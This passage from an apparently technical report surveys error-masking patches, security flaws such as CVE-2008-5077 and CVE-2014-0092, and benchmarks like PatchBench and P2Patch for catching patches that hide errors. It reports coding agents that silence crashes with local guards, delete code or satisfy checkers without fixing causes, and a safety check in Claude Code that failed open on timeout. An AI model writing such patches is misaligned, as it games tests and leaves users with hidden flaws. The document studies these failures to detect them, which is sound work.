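None of these comparisons separates masking patches from other patches. Three studies of AIDev come closer because they report on bug fixes separately, but they examine why maintainers reject fixes.

*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) counted 8,106 fixes by agents, of which maintainers had merged 65.0%. It sorted 326 fixes that maintainers had closed without merging under 12 reasons. The most common was that another pull request had already solved the problem (22.1%), followed by failing tests (18.1%) and incorrect or incomplete fixes (15.3%). *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) sorted 306 rejected fixes under 14 reasons, but found no clear reason for about half of the fixes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani,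 Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined rejected pull requests of every type and found that fixes were among the least likely to be merged.

None of the three has a category for hiding an error. A masking patch that a reviewer caught would probably be among the incorrect or incomplete fixes, along with every other kind of mistake. Masking patches that nobody caught matter more. Most of them should be among the merged fixes, because a masking patch can pass the tests and so avoid one of the most common reasons for rejection. Abujadallah and colleagues found a median of two comments on merged fixes, so maintainers don't seem to discuss them at length.

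*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' fixes for performance problems. It records the type of problem and whether the pull request included a measurement, so it doesn't show whether a fix for a crash left the cause in place.

No study cited here measures how often bug fixes in public repositories mask the error, whether agents or people wrote them. Such a study could draw on the fixes that Alam and colleagues counted, which include 5,267 merged ones. Reviewers could judge a sample of crash fixes written by agents and by people without knowing which was which, as the raters did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. They would need to read about 480 fixes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a difference between masking rates of 22% and 15%.

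## How attackers use suppressed errors, and how suppression hides attacks

Many suppressed errors are of no use to an attacker. If a web page shows yesterday's weather forecast because the forecast server is down, nobody gains anything by taking that server down. A suppressed error becomes exploitable when four conditions hold at once:

- The operation that failed protects something, such as a document or a region of memory.
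- An attacker can cause the failure.
- The fallback is permissive, so the program goes on to do what the operation should have prevented.
- No later check catches the mistake.

The guard that lets Ben in during an outage clearly meets three of these. The policy check protects the documents, a missing policy lets everyone in, and nothing checks Ben's permission again afterwards. Whether he can cause an outage depends on whether the company's network lets any employee overload the policy store with requests. If it doesn't, he may only have to wait, asking for the plan once an hour until the store fails by itself. The patch that substitutes an empty policy is safe from this attack because its fallback isn't permissive. A second permission check on the server that holds the documents would also stop him.

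People wrote the code in all the cases below, most of it long before language models could program. The cases show what attackers can do with a mishandled error, but not how often models write code that mishandles errors. Only one case, a bug in how Windows reads animated cursors, involves a faulty fix.

### Error codes that count as "yes"

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. An organization called a certificate authority signs the file, and a program that connects to the site checks the signature. Without that check, anyone who can intercept the connection could pose as the site.

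Many programs leave this work to a library called OpenSSL. Its function `EVP_VerifyFinal` returns 1 if a signature is good, 0 if it is wrong and -1 if an error prevented the check. In C, every number except zero counts as true, and OpenSSL's own code treated the result as a plain yes or no:

```c
if (!EVP_VerifyFinal(...))         // before the fix: rejects only 0
    reject();

if (EVP_VerifyFinal(...) <= 0)     // after the fix: rejects 0 and -1
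    reject();
```

| Signature | Function returns | Old code | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Properly formed but wrong | 0 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Malformed | -1 | Accepts | Rejects |

This flaw, CVE-2008-5077, meets all four conditions. The check protects the user from someone posing as the site, who supplies the signature and so can easily cause the error. The old code then treated the error as approval, and no later step checked the signature again. A malformed signature would therefore have been accepted, although a well-formed forgery would have been rejected. A test suite with one valid signature and one well-formed but incorrect signature would have passed despite the flaw.

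OpenSSL's official advisory, *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009), describes a flaw that affected only programs connecting to servers with DSA or ECDSA keys. Connections to servers with RSA keys, another common type, weren't affected. The owner of an affected site couldn't fix the problem alone, because the faulty check ran on the visitor's computer. OpenSSL advised owners to make sure all their clients upgraded, or else to stop using DSA and ECDSA certificates.

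The patch corrects 13 comparisons in ten files, including one in a command-line tool that would have printed "Signature OK" after an error. Other projects had made the same mistake with OpenSSL's functions. Launchpad's *CVE 2008-5077* shows that Ubuntu also had to fix its packages for `ntp`, which sets computers' clocks, and `bind9`, which looks up internet addresses. When so many programmers misread a result in the same way, the function's design is partly to blame. The related defect in `load_policy` is worse in one respect, because it discards the difference between an error and an answer, whereas OpenSSL's callers received that difference and ignored it.

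GnuTLS, another library for secure connections, had a similar flaw, CVE-2014-0092. One of its functions decides whether a certificate belongs to an authority that may sign other certificates. It should return 1 for yes and 0 for no. Simplified, it looked like this:

```c
result = read_signed_data(issuer);     // negative number on error
if (result < 0)
    goto cleanup;                      // the fix: goto fail
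...
fail:                                  // label added by the fix
    result = 0;
cleanup:
    return result;
```

When the function couldn't read the certificate, it jumped past the line that sets the result to "no" and returned a negative error code, which its caller treated as a "yes". *CVE-2014-0092 (GNUTLS-SA-2014-2)* (mancha, 2014) adapts the fix for an older version of the library. It redirects four such jumps in this function and corrects several more error paths in the code that calls it.

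In *CVE-2014-0092 gnutls*, written for the software company Red Hat, Hoger (2014) recorded that GnuTLS could accept a specially made certificate that no trusted authority had issued. According to *A Longstanding GnuTLS Certificate Validation Botch*, the flaw was in every version since the project began in late 2000, so it went unnoticed for about 13 years. An audit that Red Hat had requested uncovered it.

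Security researcher Melissa Elliott told Threatpost that the bug "does not cause anything to crash." She added that compilers can warn about mixing error codes with yes-or-no answers, but most of those warnings are harmless and programmers tend to ignore them. A crash in the same place would have annoyed people until somebody fixed it, but a wrong "yes" gave them nothing to complain about, much as Saltzer and Schroeder had predicted for systems whose errors let people in.

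### A check that the attacker can block

Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance after a thief has copied its key. Browsers traditionally checked for revocation by querying the authority's server during each connection, and they usually accepted the certificate if the server didn't answer. A thief who wants to pose as a bank generally has to intercept the victim's traffic and can then block this request too, so the check stopped only thieves who didn't block it.

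Unlike the two library flaws, this was a deliberate choice. Certificate authorities' servers sometimes fail, and hotel Wi-Fi may block them until a guest logs in. A browser that refused every certificate it couldn't confirm would cut people off from legitimate sites, and an attacker could take thousands of sites offline by overloading one authority's server.

Changing the fallback would replace one problem with another, but a browser can make the failure harder to cause by downloading a list of revoked certificates in advance. It then doesn't have to contact the authority during the connection, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking that contact, at least while the list is recent. The same approach would work for `can_read` if the company stored short-lived copies of its policies next to the documents.

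### Damaged state kept alive

The kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls memory and hardware for all other programs. When code in the Linux kernel dereferences a null pointer, the kernel usually ends the process that was running, writes a crash report called an oops to its log, and keeps the machine running. The reason, according to Jenkins (2023), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, is that "a working system is much easier to debug than a dead one".

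Security researchers had come to regard such null errors as mostly harmless, since newer protections block the older ways of exploiting them. Jenkins showed that surviving them can be dangerous. His example is a function that reports how much memory a process uses. Simplified:

```c
mm->users += 1;                    // this memory is in use
lock(mm);
...
print(mm->first_region->start);    // null: the kernel ends the process here
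...
unlock(mm);                        // never runs
mm->users -= 1;                    // never runs
```

The function crashes if the process it reports on has no memory regions left. The kernel then discards the process that was running the function, without undoing what the function had started. Each crash leaves five things behind, and Jenkins worked out what an attacker could do with each.

| Left behind | Use to an attacker |
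|---|---|
| Lock on the open file | None; later operations on the file hang |
| Lock on the process's memory | None; some later operations hang |
| Extra count on the open file | None; the stuck lock prevents a second increase |
| Extra count on the process | None; this counter stops at its maximum |
| Extra count on the memory | Grows with every fault and eventually wraps around to zero |

The last two rows differ only in the type of counter. The kernel counted references to the process with a safe Linux type that stays at its maximum once reached. It still counted references to the memory with an older type, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion increases. The kernel cleans up the memory when this count reaches zero, so a false zero makes it clean up memory that other processes are still using. Jenkins got the kernel to release the same table twice, an error that attackers can often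 use to take control of a machine. He didn't build the rest of the attack, but he had no doubt that somebody could.

Reaching the false zero took about eight days on an ordinary desktop installation, at roughly 6,200 faults a second. It would take more than two years on a server that sends its log to a serial console, a slow text connection for administrators.

The kernel logged every one of these errors rather than suppressing them. An attack could fill the log with billions of crash reports and still succeed if nobody acted on them. The kernel was vulnerable because it carried on with a wrong count and had nothing to catch it.

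Programmers fixed this null error in October 2022. Jenkins considers a second change more important, a limit on the number of oopses before the kernel stops the machine. Horn (2022), in *[PATCH] exit*, proposed it that November, arguing that bugs that "look completely unexploitable" can become exploitable through frequent crashes if each crash raises a counter. Cook (2023), in *Please add oops_limit to -stable*, then asked for it to be added to the long-lived kernel versions that most machines run. At the speed of Jenkins's demonstration, a machine would reach the default limit of 10,000 oopses in under two seconds. Reaching the false zero takes about 430,000 times as many.

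The limit only caps how many faults an attacker can trigger, so it wouldn't stop an attack that needs just a few hundred. It also doesn't repair the locks and counts that the faults leave behind.

A guard would have been a good fix for the original bug. A process without memory regions has nothing to report, so the function could have skipped the failing line and run the two cleanup lines. RCV's rule of reading a null as zero would have had the same result. Here the harm came from stopping halfway through an operation, which MITRE warns is a danger of sudden crashes.

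### An exception handler that allowed retries

In 2007, attackers were exploiting a flaw in how Windows read animated cursors, such as the turning hourglass shown while a program is busy. A web page can deliver a cursor file. One kind of block in the file should always hold 36 bytes, but the file also includes a field for the block's size, and Windows copied that many bytes. If the size was too large, Windows wrote past the end of a buffer on the call stack.

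The same overflow had come to light in this function in 2004, and Microsoft had patched it. Ferrie (2007), in *ANI-hilate this week*, explains what went wrong. The earlier patch required the first such block to be exactly 36 bytes long. For any further blocks, the code did this:

```c
copy(stack_buffer, block.data, block.size);   // the file sets the size
copy(result, stack_buffer, 36);
if (block.size != 36)
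    reject();                                 // too late
```

A test that replayed the earlier attack would have passed on the patched version, because that attack used the first block. Wang and colleagues would probably classify the patch as incomplete coverage. The 2007 patch moved the check for later blocks before the copy. Ferrie would have preferred to copy exactly 36 bytes every time, which removes both the overflow and the need for a check. In his view, the way to patch bad code is to remove it, "not to add new bad code that hides the old bad code".

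The function that called this code had an exception handler that ignored almost any error and returned success. That made the overflow easier to exploit in Windows Vista. Vista loads programs at partly random addresses, so an attacker who overwrites the stack has to guess where the useful code is. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, which ends the attempt and may alert the user.

There were only 256 possible locations, so a single guess would succeed 0.4% of the time and crash the program the other 99.6%. The random addresses were a good defense only as long as wrong guesses caused crashes. The handler kept failed guesses from having any visible effect, so an attacker could try every location in turn and would need about 128 attempts on average.

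Microsoft accepted this criticism. Michael Howard, one of its security specialists, said in a statement that a catch-all handler isn't a security bug by itself but can help an attacker if it surrounds vulnerable code (quoted in Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista*). *Microsoft to Fix Development with Lessons Learned from ANI* (Vaas, 2007) reported that the company promised closer attention to handlers that could mask vulnerabilities.

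It is hard to know how much the handler contributed to real attacks. Ferrie describes another way around the random addresses that doesn't depend on the handler. Vista also restricted what Internet Explorer could do, and Howard said these restrictions had stopped the known attacks, although attackers could write ones that got past them. Another defense, which prevents the processor from running data as code, was off by default in the most widely used version of the browser.

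David LeBlanc, a colleague of Howard's, takes a stricter view in Microsoft's *More on Exception Handlers*. He argues that once an attacker has corrupted a program's memory, anything the program does "except crash" is dangerous. He still allows a program to try to save the user's document before it exits, and he accepts that the information needed to fix the bug has to be collected, preferably by a separate process. He also approves of handlers for specific, well-understood errors, such as one that catches an integer overflow and returns a failure code. He objects to programmers who catch everything because they haven't found the real problem or wrongly believe they have fixed it.

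The cursor handler ran after the overflow had damaged the stack, and it let the attacker try again, whereas the failure-oblivious compiler discards a bad write before it does any damage.

Restarting a crashed program can have a similar effect. Some servers replace a crashed process with a copy that uses the same memory addresses, so an attacker can learn a little from each crash and continue with the next copy. An administrator who sees hundreds of these crashes in an hour has reason to investigate, but with the cursor handler there would have been no trail of crashes to notice.

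### Crash reports as evidence of attacks

When a Windows program crashes, Windows Error Reporting offers to send a report to Microsoft. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, by Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, describes how the system collected billions of reports from about a billion machines in ten years and grouped them so that programmers could see which bugs to fix first.

Many of the error reports involved malware. Microsoft's *Another interesting detail from the analysis of Windows Error Reporting data* (2008) lists the top causes of crashes in Windows Explorer, the file browser, measured in arbitrary units. Variants of a single virus took the first six places, with 4 to 6 million units each. The first ordinary bug came seventh, with 50,000.

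John Lambert, who worked on security at Microsoft, described a more targeted use of the reports in an interview with Rhysider for the podcast *Darknet Diaries*. In 2007, a customer told the company about an attack on the Windows software that looks up internet addresses, and engineers went back through its crash reports. The software was so reliable that the only recent crashes came from attacks, and the reports had been arriving well before the customer called.

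Lambert concluded that he could look for unknown attacks by studying the ones that failed. An attack written for the English version of Windows, for example, may crash the Chinese version because its memory is arranged slightly differently. Microsoft was receiving more than a billion reports a month, so he narrowed them down by the kinds of programs attackers target and the typical ways attacks fail. In a later blog post, quoted in inks' *The Inside Story Behind MS08-067* (2017), he called himself an "exploit failure engineer".

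On September 25, 2008, he opened a report about a Windows service that had already crashed millions of times, nearly always because of attacks on an old vulnerability. This report also contained attack code, but the computer already had the patch for the old vulnerability, and the attack used a technique he had not seen used against it. He couldn't find the flaw. A colleague who expected a false alarm studied the report for a couple of days and found a vulnerability that would let an attacker take over a Windows computer through the network, without a password or any action by its user.

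| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 17 | First known attacks |
| September 25 | Lambert opens the crash report |
| October 6 | Microsoft starts its emergency response |
| October 23 | Microsoft releases the patch, MS08-067 |
| November 21 | First version of the Conficker worm appears |
| December 29 | A more effective version begins to spread |

Except for the date of Lambert's discovery, these dates come from *MS08-067*, a retrospective by Mador, Childs and Misner, who worked on the response. The attackers had 67 days before the patch came out. Lambert thinks they could have continued for years if he hadn't noticed their failures. About 409 million computers received the patch within a week, which limited the damage from Conficker, a program that spread by itself between unpatched machines. Conficker still infected about ten million computers, according to Rhysider.

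After his first find, Lambert could follow the attack from country to country because each new crash report contained the same code, which contacted the same server in Japan. Those reports stopped when Microsoft announced the patch. A day or so later, crash reports began to arrive from security companies that were reproducing the flaw, and then from new attackers who had studied the patch.

If the vulnerable service had used a handler like the one in the cursor code, it would probably have kept running after the failed attacks, leaving no crash to report. Microsoft would have depended on a victim noticing the intrusion. Rhysider suggests that attackers could have switched off error reporting on the machines they attacked to hide themselves. A handler that suppresses every crash has the same effect without any action by the attackers, even on machines where the attack fails.

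Crash reports reveal only some attacks. Lambert never learned whether one attack in a hundred crashed or one in a thousand. Three hundred attacks have a 95% chance of producing at least one crash at the higher rate, but only a 26% chance at the lower one, and some users decline to send the report. An attack that works every time produces no crash reports. Crash reports also wouldn't have revealed attacks on the signature flaws in OpenSSL and GnuTLS, because exploiting those flaws didn't crash the program.

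Error reports can also help attackers if they are sent unprotected. Virus Bulletin's *Windows Error Reporting used to discover new attacks* (2014) describes how the security company Websense found unknown attacks in such reports, and criticizes sending them unencrypted.

### Why fuzzers need crashes

Error suppression also undermines fuzzing, which is used to find bugs before attackers do. A fuzzer can try millions of inputs because it only checks for crashes, so nobody has to specify the correct output for each input. A handler that turns a crash into an apparently normal result hides the bug from the fuzzer without fixing it.

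Suppose a corrupted record in the policy store gives a document's `readers` as the number 5 instead of a list of names. Python can't search for a name inside a number, so the original `can_read` raises an error. A fuzzer that feeds it random policies would soon find this case. The catch-all patch returns `True` instead, so the fuzzer records a normal run even though anyone can now read a document whose policy is corrupt. To find the problem, someone would have to add rules to the fuzzing test for who can read each document, which is much more work than watching for crashes.

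A memory-error sanitizer can usually expose suppressed memory errors in C programs, because it doesn't depend on a handler to report them. It wouldn't help with `can_read`, which makes no invalid memory accesses.

In *Crash Course*, a guide to judging whether a crash is exploitable, Abouchaev, Hasse and other Microsoft security staff use the cursor bug to warn that some failures are impossible to observe from outside. According to Howard, Microsoft's fuzzers missed the bug because none of the sample files contained a second block of the vulnerable kind. Although the company had fuzzed the cursor code extensively, the fuzzers never triggered the overflow, so there was no failure for the handler to hide. Better samples would have reached the faulty code, and the handler would have mattered only then.

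Crash reports from users can reveal bugs that testing missed. Lambert told Rhysider that Microsoft made about 100,000 changes to Vista because of automated code analysis, then found another 5,000 bugs through crash reports. If Vista's programs had caught and ignored the errors behind those crashes, many of the 5,000 bugs would probably have stayed in the product, including any vulnerabilities.

### When a crash is the attack

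An attacker may want a program to stop. The goal of a denial-of-service attack is to make a system unavailable, and if a server crashes on a malformed request, anyone who can send one can shut it down. The crash provides evidence, but that may be little help to a hospital whose systems are offline.

How serious a crash is depends on the program. In Microsoft's *Crashes Are Bad, OK?*, a former penetration tester (someone authorized to attack systems to find their weaknesses) compares crashing a program on someone's own computer to ringing a doorbell and running away. He takes server crashes more seriously, especially if the attacker can impersonate the server while it is down, and he counts depriving people of something they need as a real attack. Abouchaev and colleagues likewise give denial of service high priority on servers and medium priority on workstations.

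The doorbell comparison understates the harm of a crash even for some personal software. The bad message that kept the mail reader Pine from starting locked its user out of all their mail. How long a crash keeps people from their work is a better measure of its harm than the type of computer it happens on.

However, a program can usually do something other than crash or carry on. The root-cause fix for `can_read` refuses Ben's request and reports the outage, while the web server continues to handle requests that don't need the policy store. But if Ben can overload the store, he can now lock the whole staff out of every document. Under the catch-all patch, the same attack would give everybody access to those documents.

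For most documents, locking staff out does less harm than letting the wrong person in. Staff complain within minutes, and access returns when the store recovers. Nobody can take back a confidential plan that Ben has copied, and the company may never learn that he has it. The reverse can be true in an emergency room, where a doctor without access to a patient's records may give the wrong drug. It may be better there to grant access, alert someone immediately and review every use afterwards. This design still fails open, but it makes an attacker's access easy to notice.

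If an attacker may already have damaged a program's memory, refusing one request isn't enough, because the code that refuses may be damaged too. The practical choice is then how much to stop. Many Linux systems keep running after a null error in the kernel, because otherwise any user who found one could bring the machine down by triggering it once. With the limit of 10,000 faults, the system still survives accidental ones, but a persistent attacker can force a shutdown. An administrator who wants the machine to stop at the first fault can set the limit to one.

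## Tests of methods for catching masking patches

A method for catching masking patches has to trigger the original failure again and check what the program does instead of crashing. Few published methods do both. Many only detect crashes, some compare the patched program with a correct version, and others evaluate the patch by its text.

### Failure-path tests

The outage test in the policy example causes the failure but asserts nothing about the result. A stricter version, together with a test for public documents, could look like this:

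```python
def test_outage():
    save_policy("plan", readers=["ben"])
    can_read("ben", "plan")              # a policy the program may remember
    save_policy("plan", readers=["ana"]) # Ben loses access
    with store_down(), captured_log() as log:
        assert not can_read("ben", "plan")
    assert log.errors                    # operators can find the error

def test_public_document():
    assert can_read("ana", "menu")       # nobody has restricted the menu
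```

| Version of the code | Refuses Ben | Logs an error | Opens the public document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch everything and allow | No | No | Yes |
| Null as "no restrictions" | No | No | Yes |
| Guard around the check | No | No | Yes |
| Old policy reused | No | No | No |
| Catch everything, log, allow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Empty policy substituted | Yes | No | No |
| Refuse and report | Yes | Yes | No |
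| Outage kept apart from "no policy" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first assertion rejects all five permissive patches. It catches the patch that reuses the old policy only because the test removes Ben's access before the outage. If the old policy had never listed him, that patch would have refused him. Only the root-cause fix passes all three assertions.

A failure-path test covers only the failure it causes. A patch that refused everyone during an outage but let everyone in when a policy was corrupt would pass both tests. Simulating the outage is easy here because a single function makes all the calls to the store. A disk that fills up halfway through a write is harder to simulate. Somebody also has to decide what the program should do after the failure.

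Sometimes code should raise an exception. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes giving models existing code and a test that passes only if the program raises a particular exception, then asking them to add the missing error handling. A patch that swallows the exception fails such a test.

Models do not yet write these tests reliably. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that test suites written by models caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the models had a written specification and inputs that triggered the faults. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter standard, requiring a model's tests to pass on the correct fix and fail on every wrong patch in a small collection, mostly failed repair attempts by other models. The best test-writing score in any of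 three languages was 25.0%, whereas the best score for fixing Python bugs was 68.9%. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, so newer ones may do better.

*SWE-Cycle* (2026) uses a simpler check that involves no wrong patches. A model undoes the fix and reruns the agent's tests to see whether they fail. The original outage test would pass this check because it fails on the unpatched code, yet it accepts all four masking patches. A better check would replace the fix with a deliberately bad one, such as a handler that catches everything and returns `True`, and require the tests to fail. This is a form of mutation testing, in which programmers break code on purpose to see whether the tests fail. Sonwane and colleagues' method is similar, but they didn't use error hiding as a criterion for choosing their wrong patches.

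### Comparing a patch with a correct fix

AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in April 2025, applied two more checks to patches that had stopped a crash. First, a fuzzer ran the patched program for ten minutes. Then a debugger script ran it alongside the developers' fixed version and compared variables and return values in the calling functions just above both patches.

The models produced patches that stopped the crash in about 60% of 113 cases, but patches that passed both checks in only 5% to 11%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 69 patches stopped the crash and 6 passed both checks. These models are now obsolete, and Meta's simple patch generator prompted them to assume that the cause was in a function on the crash stack, which encourages adding guards there.

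Security experts read 44 of Llama 4 Maverick's patches that had survived the fuzzing and judged only 5 correct. The comparison with the correct version accepted those 5 and rejected 32 of the 39 incorrect patches, so 7 of the 12 it accepted were wrong. Five correct patches are too few to show that the comparison rarely rejects correct ones, and its true acceptance rate for them could be as low as 55%.

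The reference fix can itself hide an error. Meta's announcement illustrates such repairs with a program that copies text into an eight-byte buffer without checking the text's length. The sample fix copies only the first seven characters. This prevents the buffer overflow, but the program now cuts off longer text without telling the user. If the reference fix did this, a patch that did the same would pass the comparison.

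Shen and colleagues used newer models and more thorough checks in PatchBench. On average across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but the agents fully solved only 45.3% of the tasks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 81 patches that stopped the crash but failed a later check, and 41 of these were incomplete local guards. Other agents deleted code, including one that avoided an overflow in nDPI, a network analysis library, by removing the whole block that extracts details of encrypted connections.

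PatchBench compares the programs' final outputs because two correct programs may differ in their internal variables. Without this comparison, the average solved rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Only this comparison rejected 18 of the Codex patches. Manual review found all 18 to be wrong, which suggests that the comparison raises few false alarms.

However, PatchBench compares outputs only on inputs that crash neither the vulnerable program nor the fixed one. On inputs that crashed the vulnerable program, a patch passes if the sanitizer reports nothing, so a silent guard that affects only those inputs can pass. In the policy example, the four masking patches differ from the root-cause fix only during an outage and for public documents, and the original code crashes in both cases. All four would pass unless a unit test covered one of those cases. Meta's script also tried to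 compare the programs on the crashing input, but in some cases the correct version never reached the point of comparison.

Both methods need a correct fix, which a team doesn't have when it is patching a new bug. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead. This would reveal accidental changes on ordinary inputs, but it might also reject a correct fix that changes behavior on purpose.

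Benchmark designers can also check patches with the tests that developers add when they fix a bug. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) did this for 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 101 of them, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the developers' new tests. By contrast, 94.6% of all the model's patches passed the projects' older tests.

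The 33 failures can't all be counted as masking. Le and colleagues conclude that models are getting better at suppressing symptoms, but their main example of a failed patch fails the developers' test because it reports too many errors. PHP's `range` function crashed on certain mixtures of types, and the patch raises an error for every mixture that includes a non-string, even `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept.

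### Attacking the patch

The system in *P2Patch* tests each patch by trying to break it, without relying on a known fix. An agent called the exploiter reads a description of the vulnerability and writes a working attack. A second agent patches the program until the attack fails. The exploiter then attacks the patched program, and the final patch must block every attack that succeeds. This continues for up to four rounds. A script, rather than either agent, runs the attacks and checks whether they worked.

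The paper opens with a human-written fix to plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could make the library write files outside the chosen folder. In 2016 its developers added a check that each file's path starts with the folder's path. That stopped the reported attack, but `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also starts with `/tmp/x/target`, so an attacker could still write to a neighboring folder. The developers fixed this in 2025.

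The researchers ran the system on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. The exploiter got past a patch in 41% of runs. That figure is an upper limit for distinct attacks, because the script rejected exact repeats but didn't check whether a new attack differed in substance.

They then tested the final patches with human-written attacks that the agents had never seen. For comparison, the same model patched each program in a single pass, without attacks to guide it.

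| Average per vulnerability | Single pass | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attacks that the official fix stops | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Blocked attacks that the official fix misses | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Cost | $0.45 | $2.09 |

The second row covers the 40 vulnerabilities with a known gap in the official fix. On the first measure, 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities had the same score with both methods. The paper reports one net improvement for every 7.2 vulnerabilities, which comes to about $12 of extra spending per improvement.

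The method works well for incomplete patches like the one in plexus-utils, but less well for patches that replace a crash with unauthorized access, because each new attack must exploit the reported weakness. An attack in which Ben reads the plan would count if the report described unauthorized access to documents, but would probably be out of scope if the report described only the crash in `can_read`. In either case, the method would not catch the patch that silently substitutes an empty policy, because an attacker gains nothing from it.

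Two people also reviewed each patch that passed the automated checks, looking for weakened security code and other faults. When GPT-5.6 Luna filled both roles, the reviewers rejected 26 patches.

### Checks that fail open

Checks can also fail open. Meta's script treats a patch as preserving the program's behavior if the comparison times out for both versions. Le and colleagues found another case in Claude Code, which used a smaller model to check whether each shell command was safe. In their setup, the requests to that model couldn't get through, so each timed out after about two minutes and Claude Code ran the command anyway.

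P2Patch's script records an attack as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and an inconclusive run never counts in a patch's favor. If the script allowed only two results, a patch that broke the build or the attack program could appear to have fixed the vulnerability.

### Overfitting detectors

Patch overfitting detectors try to pick out the wrong patches among those that pass the tests. Williams and colleagues tested six of them on the 819 patches from older repair tools and the 170 from RepairLLaMA. One crashed on more than half of the older tools' patches, so they left it out of the main comparison. Two of the others show the usual tradeoff:

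| | LLM4PatchCorrect, a language model | Invalidator, which runs extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches kept, older tools | 45% | 92% |
| Wrong patches rejected, older tools | 87% | 35% |
| Correct patches kept, RepairLLaMA | 37% | 89% |
| Wrong patches rejected, RepairLLaMA | 77% | 12% |
| Time per patch | 8 to 10 seconds | 3 to 5 minutes |

On the RepairLLaMA patches, no detector did significantly better than chance on a measure that accounts for both kinds of mistake.

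The paper's headline result is that random selection outperforms the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector. The baseline is the number of patches a developer must read, in random order, to have a 95% chance of finding a correct one. Suppose a bug has 4 correct patches and 6 wrong ones. Reading 5 of them gives the following chance, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n:

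```
1 − C(6, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 6 / 252 ≈ 97.6%
```

Four patches would give only 92.9%, so the baseline for this bug is 5. A detector's score is the number of wrong patches it accepts plus one, which assumes the developer always reads the wrong ones first. A detector that accepted all ten patches would score 7, which is worse than the baseline, although its user would be no worse off than someone who picked at random.

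The percentages also include ties, and for 16 of the 45 bugs every patch was correct, so no detector could beat random selection. On the other 29 bugs, the detector with the 71% figure beat random selection 13 times, tied 7 times and lost 9 times. It still isn't useful, because its verdicts on individual patches were about as good as guessing. The detectors' high error rates are stronger evidence against relying on them than the comparison with random selection. Williams and colleagues don't report results for masking patches separately, so a detector could do better or worse on those.

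### Static rules

A linter scans source code for suspicious patterns in seconds and needs no tests. In the policy example, a rule against broad handlers would flag the catch-all patch, including the variant that logs the error. It would miss the guard, the null treated as "no restrictions" and the reused policy, because none of them contains a handler. A rule against handlers that neither log an error nor pass it on would have flagged `load_policy`, where the defect is, before anybody wrote a patch.

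Rules about handlers also miss many superficial security fixes. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 confirmed security failures in agents' work. The agents often renamed variables or added length checks but left the vulnerable call in place.

There is little evidence on false alarms. In six company systems built with AI assistance, Parris's scanner produced 4,120 findings in 1,643 files, of which 1,239 concerned broad or silent exception handling. Parris doesn't estimate how many of the 4,120 findings are false alarms. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 340 hours. A team could reduce the work by reading only the findings on lines that a patch adds or changes, but it would then miss old defects like the one in `load_policy`.

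Sonwane and colleagues gave agents groups of a linter's style warnings to clear. They scored the share removed, with a deduction for new warnings and a score of zero if a test failed. The best averages were 61.2% for Python, 35.6% for C++ and 27.3% for Java. These scores don't measure whether the agents fixed the underlying problems. A model can satisfy a checker by adding a guard that hides the problem, as the experiment with Java null warnings showed.

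### Model reviewers

A reviewer that understands the code could notice a permissive fallback that no simple rule describes. Parris tested MiniMax M2 as a reviewer on three files. Of the checks that his scanner had failed, the model passed 2 of 7 in the first file and all 15 in the other two.

Nobody read the code to check whether the scanner or the model was right about these 17 checks, so the model may have missed anywhere from none to 77% of the real problems. The three files also came from the project in which Parris first noticed the pattern. Warnings in one file tend to have related causes, so the 22 checks are closer to three independent observations than to 22.

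*PATCHEVAL* (2025) reports a larger comparison, in which a model's verdicts on vulnerability patches matched dynamic test results about 80% of the time. The model sometimes rejected valid patches that looked different from the developers' fix. But a masking patch can pass dynamic tests, and if the model correctly rejected one that did, that would count as a disagreement.

The results for LLM4PatchCorrect are more informative because people had labeled the patches. Of the RepairLLaMA patches it approved, 49% were correct, compared with 37% of the whole set. It runs on a small, old model, and current models probably do better. But newer models can still miss a known flaw. The graders in the 1Password study reportedly missed it in most of the patches that reintroduced a Linux bug.

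A better test would use patches whose faults people have already judged, and count both the masking patches a model approves and the good patches it rejects. The 305 patches that Wang and colleagues had experts rate would be a good place to start.

### Instructions to agents

Telling an agent to report errors takes almost no effort, but none of the experiments described here isolates the effect of that instruction. Measuring it would mean giving an agent the same crashes with and without the instruction, then running failure-path tests the agent hadn't seen. Some of the crashes should involve a null that is a normal result, as in `getChannel`.

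*Harness-IF* (2026) measures how often coding agents break standing rules in general. They broke rules that demanded an action 23.8% of the time and rules that forbade one 20.8% of the time. "Log every caught exception" demands an action and "no silent defaults" forbids one, so agents would break each more than a fifth of the time if they treated them like other rules. The study of agents' logging found even lower compliance, though in very few cases.

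More information can help an agent stop a crash without making its fix much better. When Le and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 28% to 36%, a difference of two bugs out of 25.

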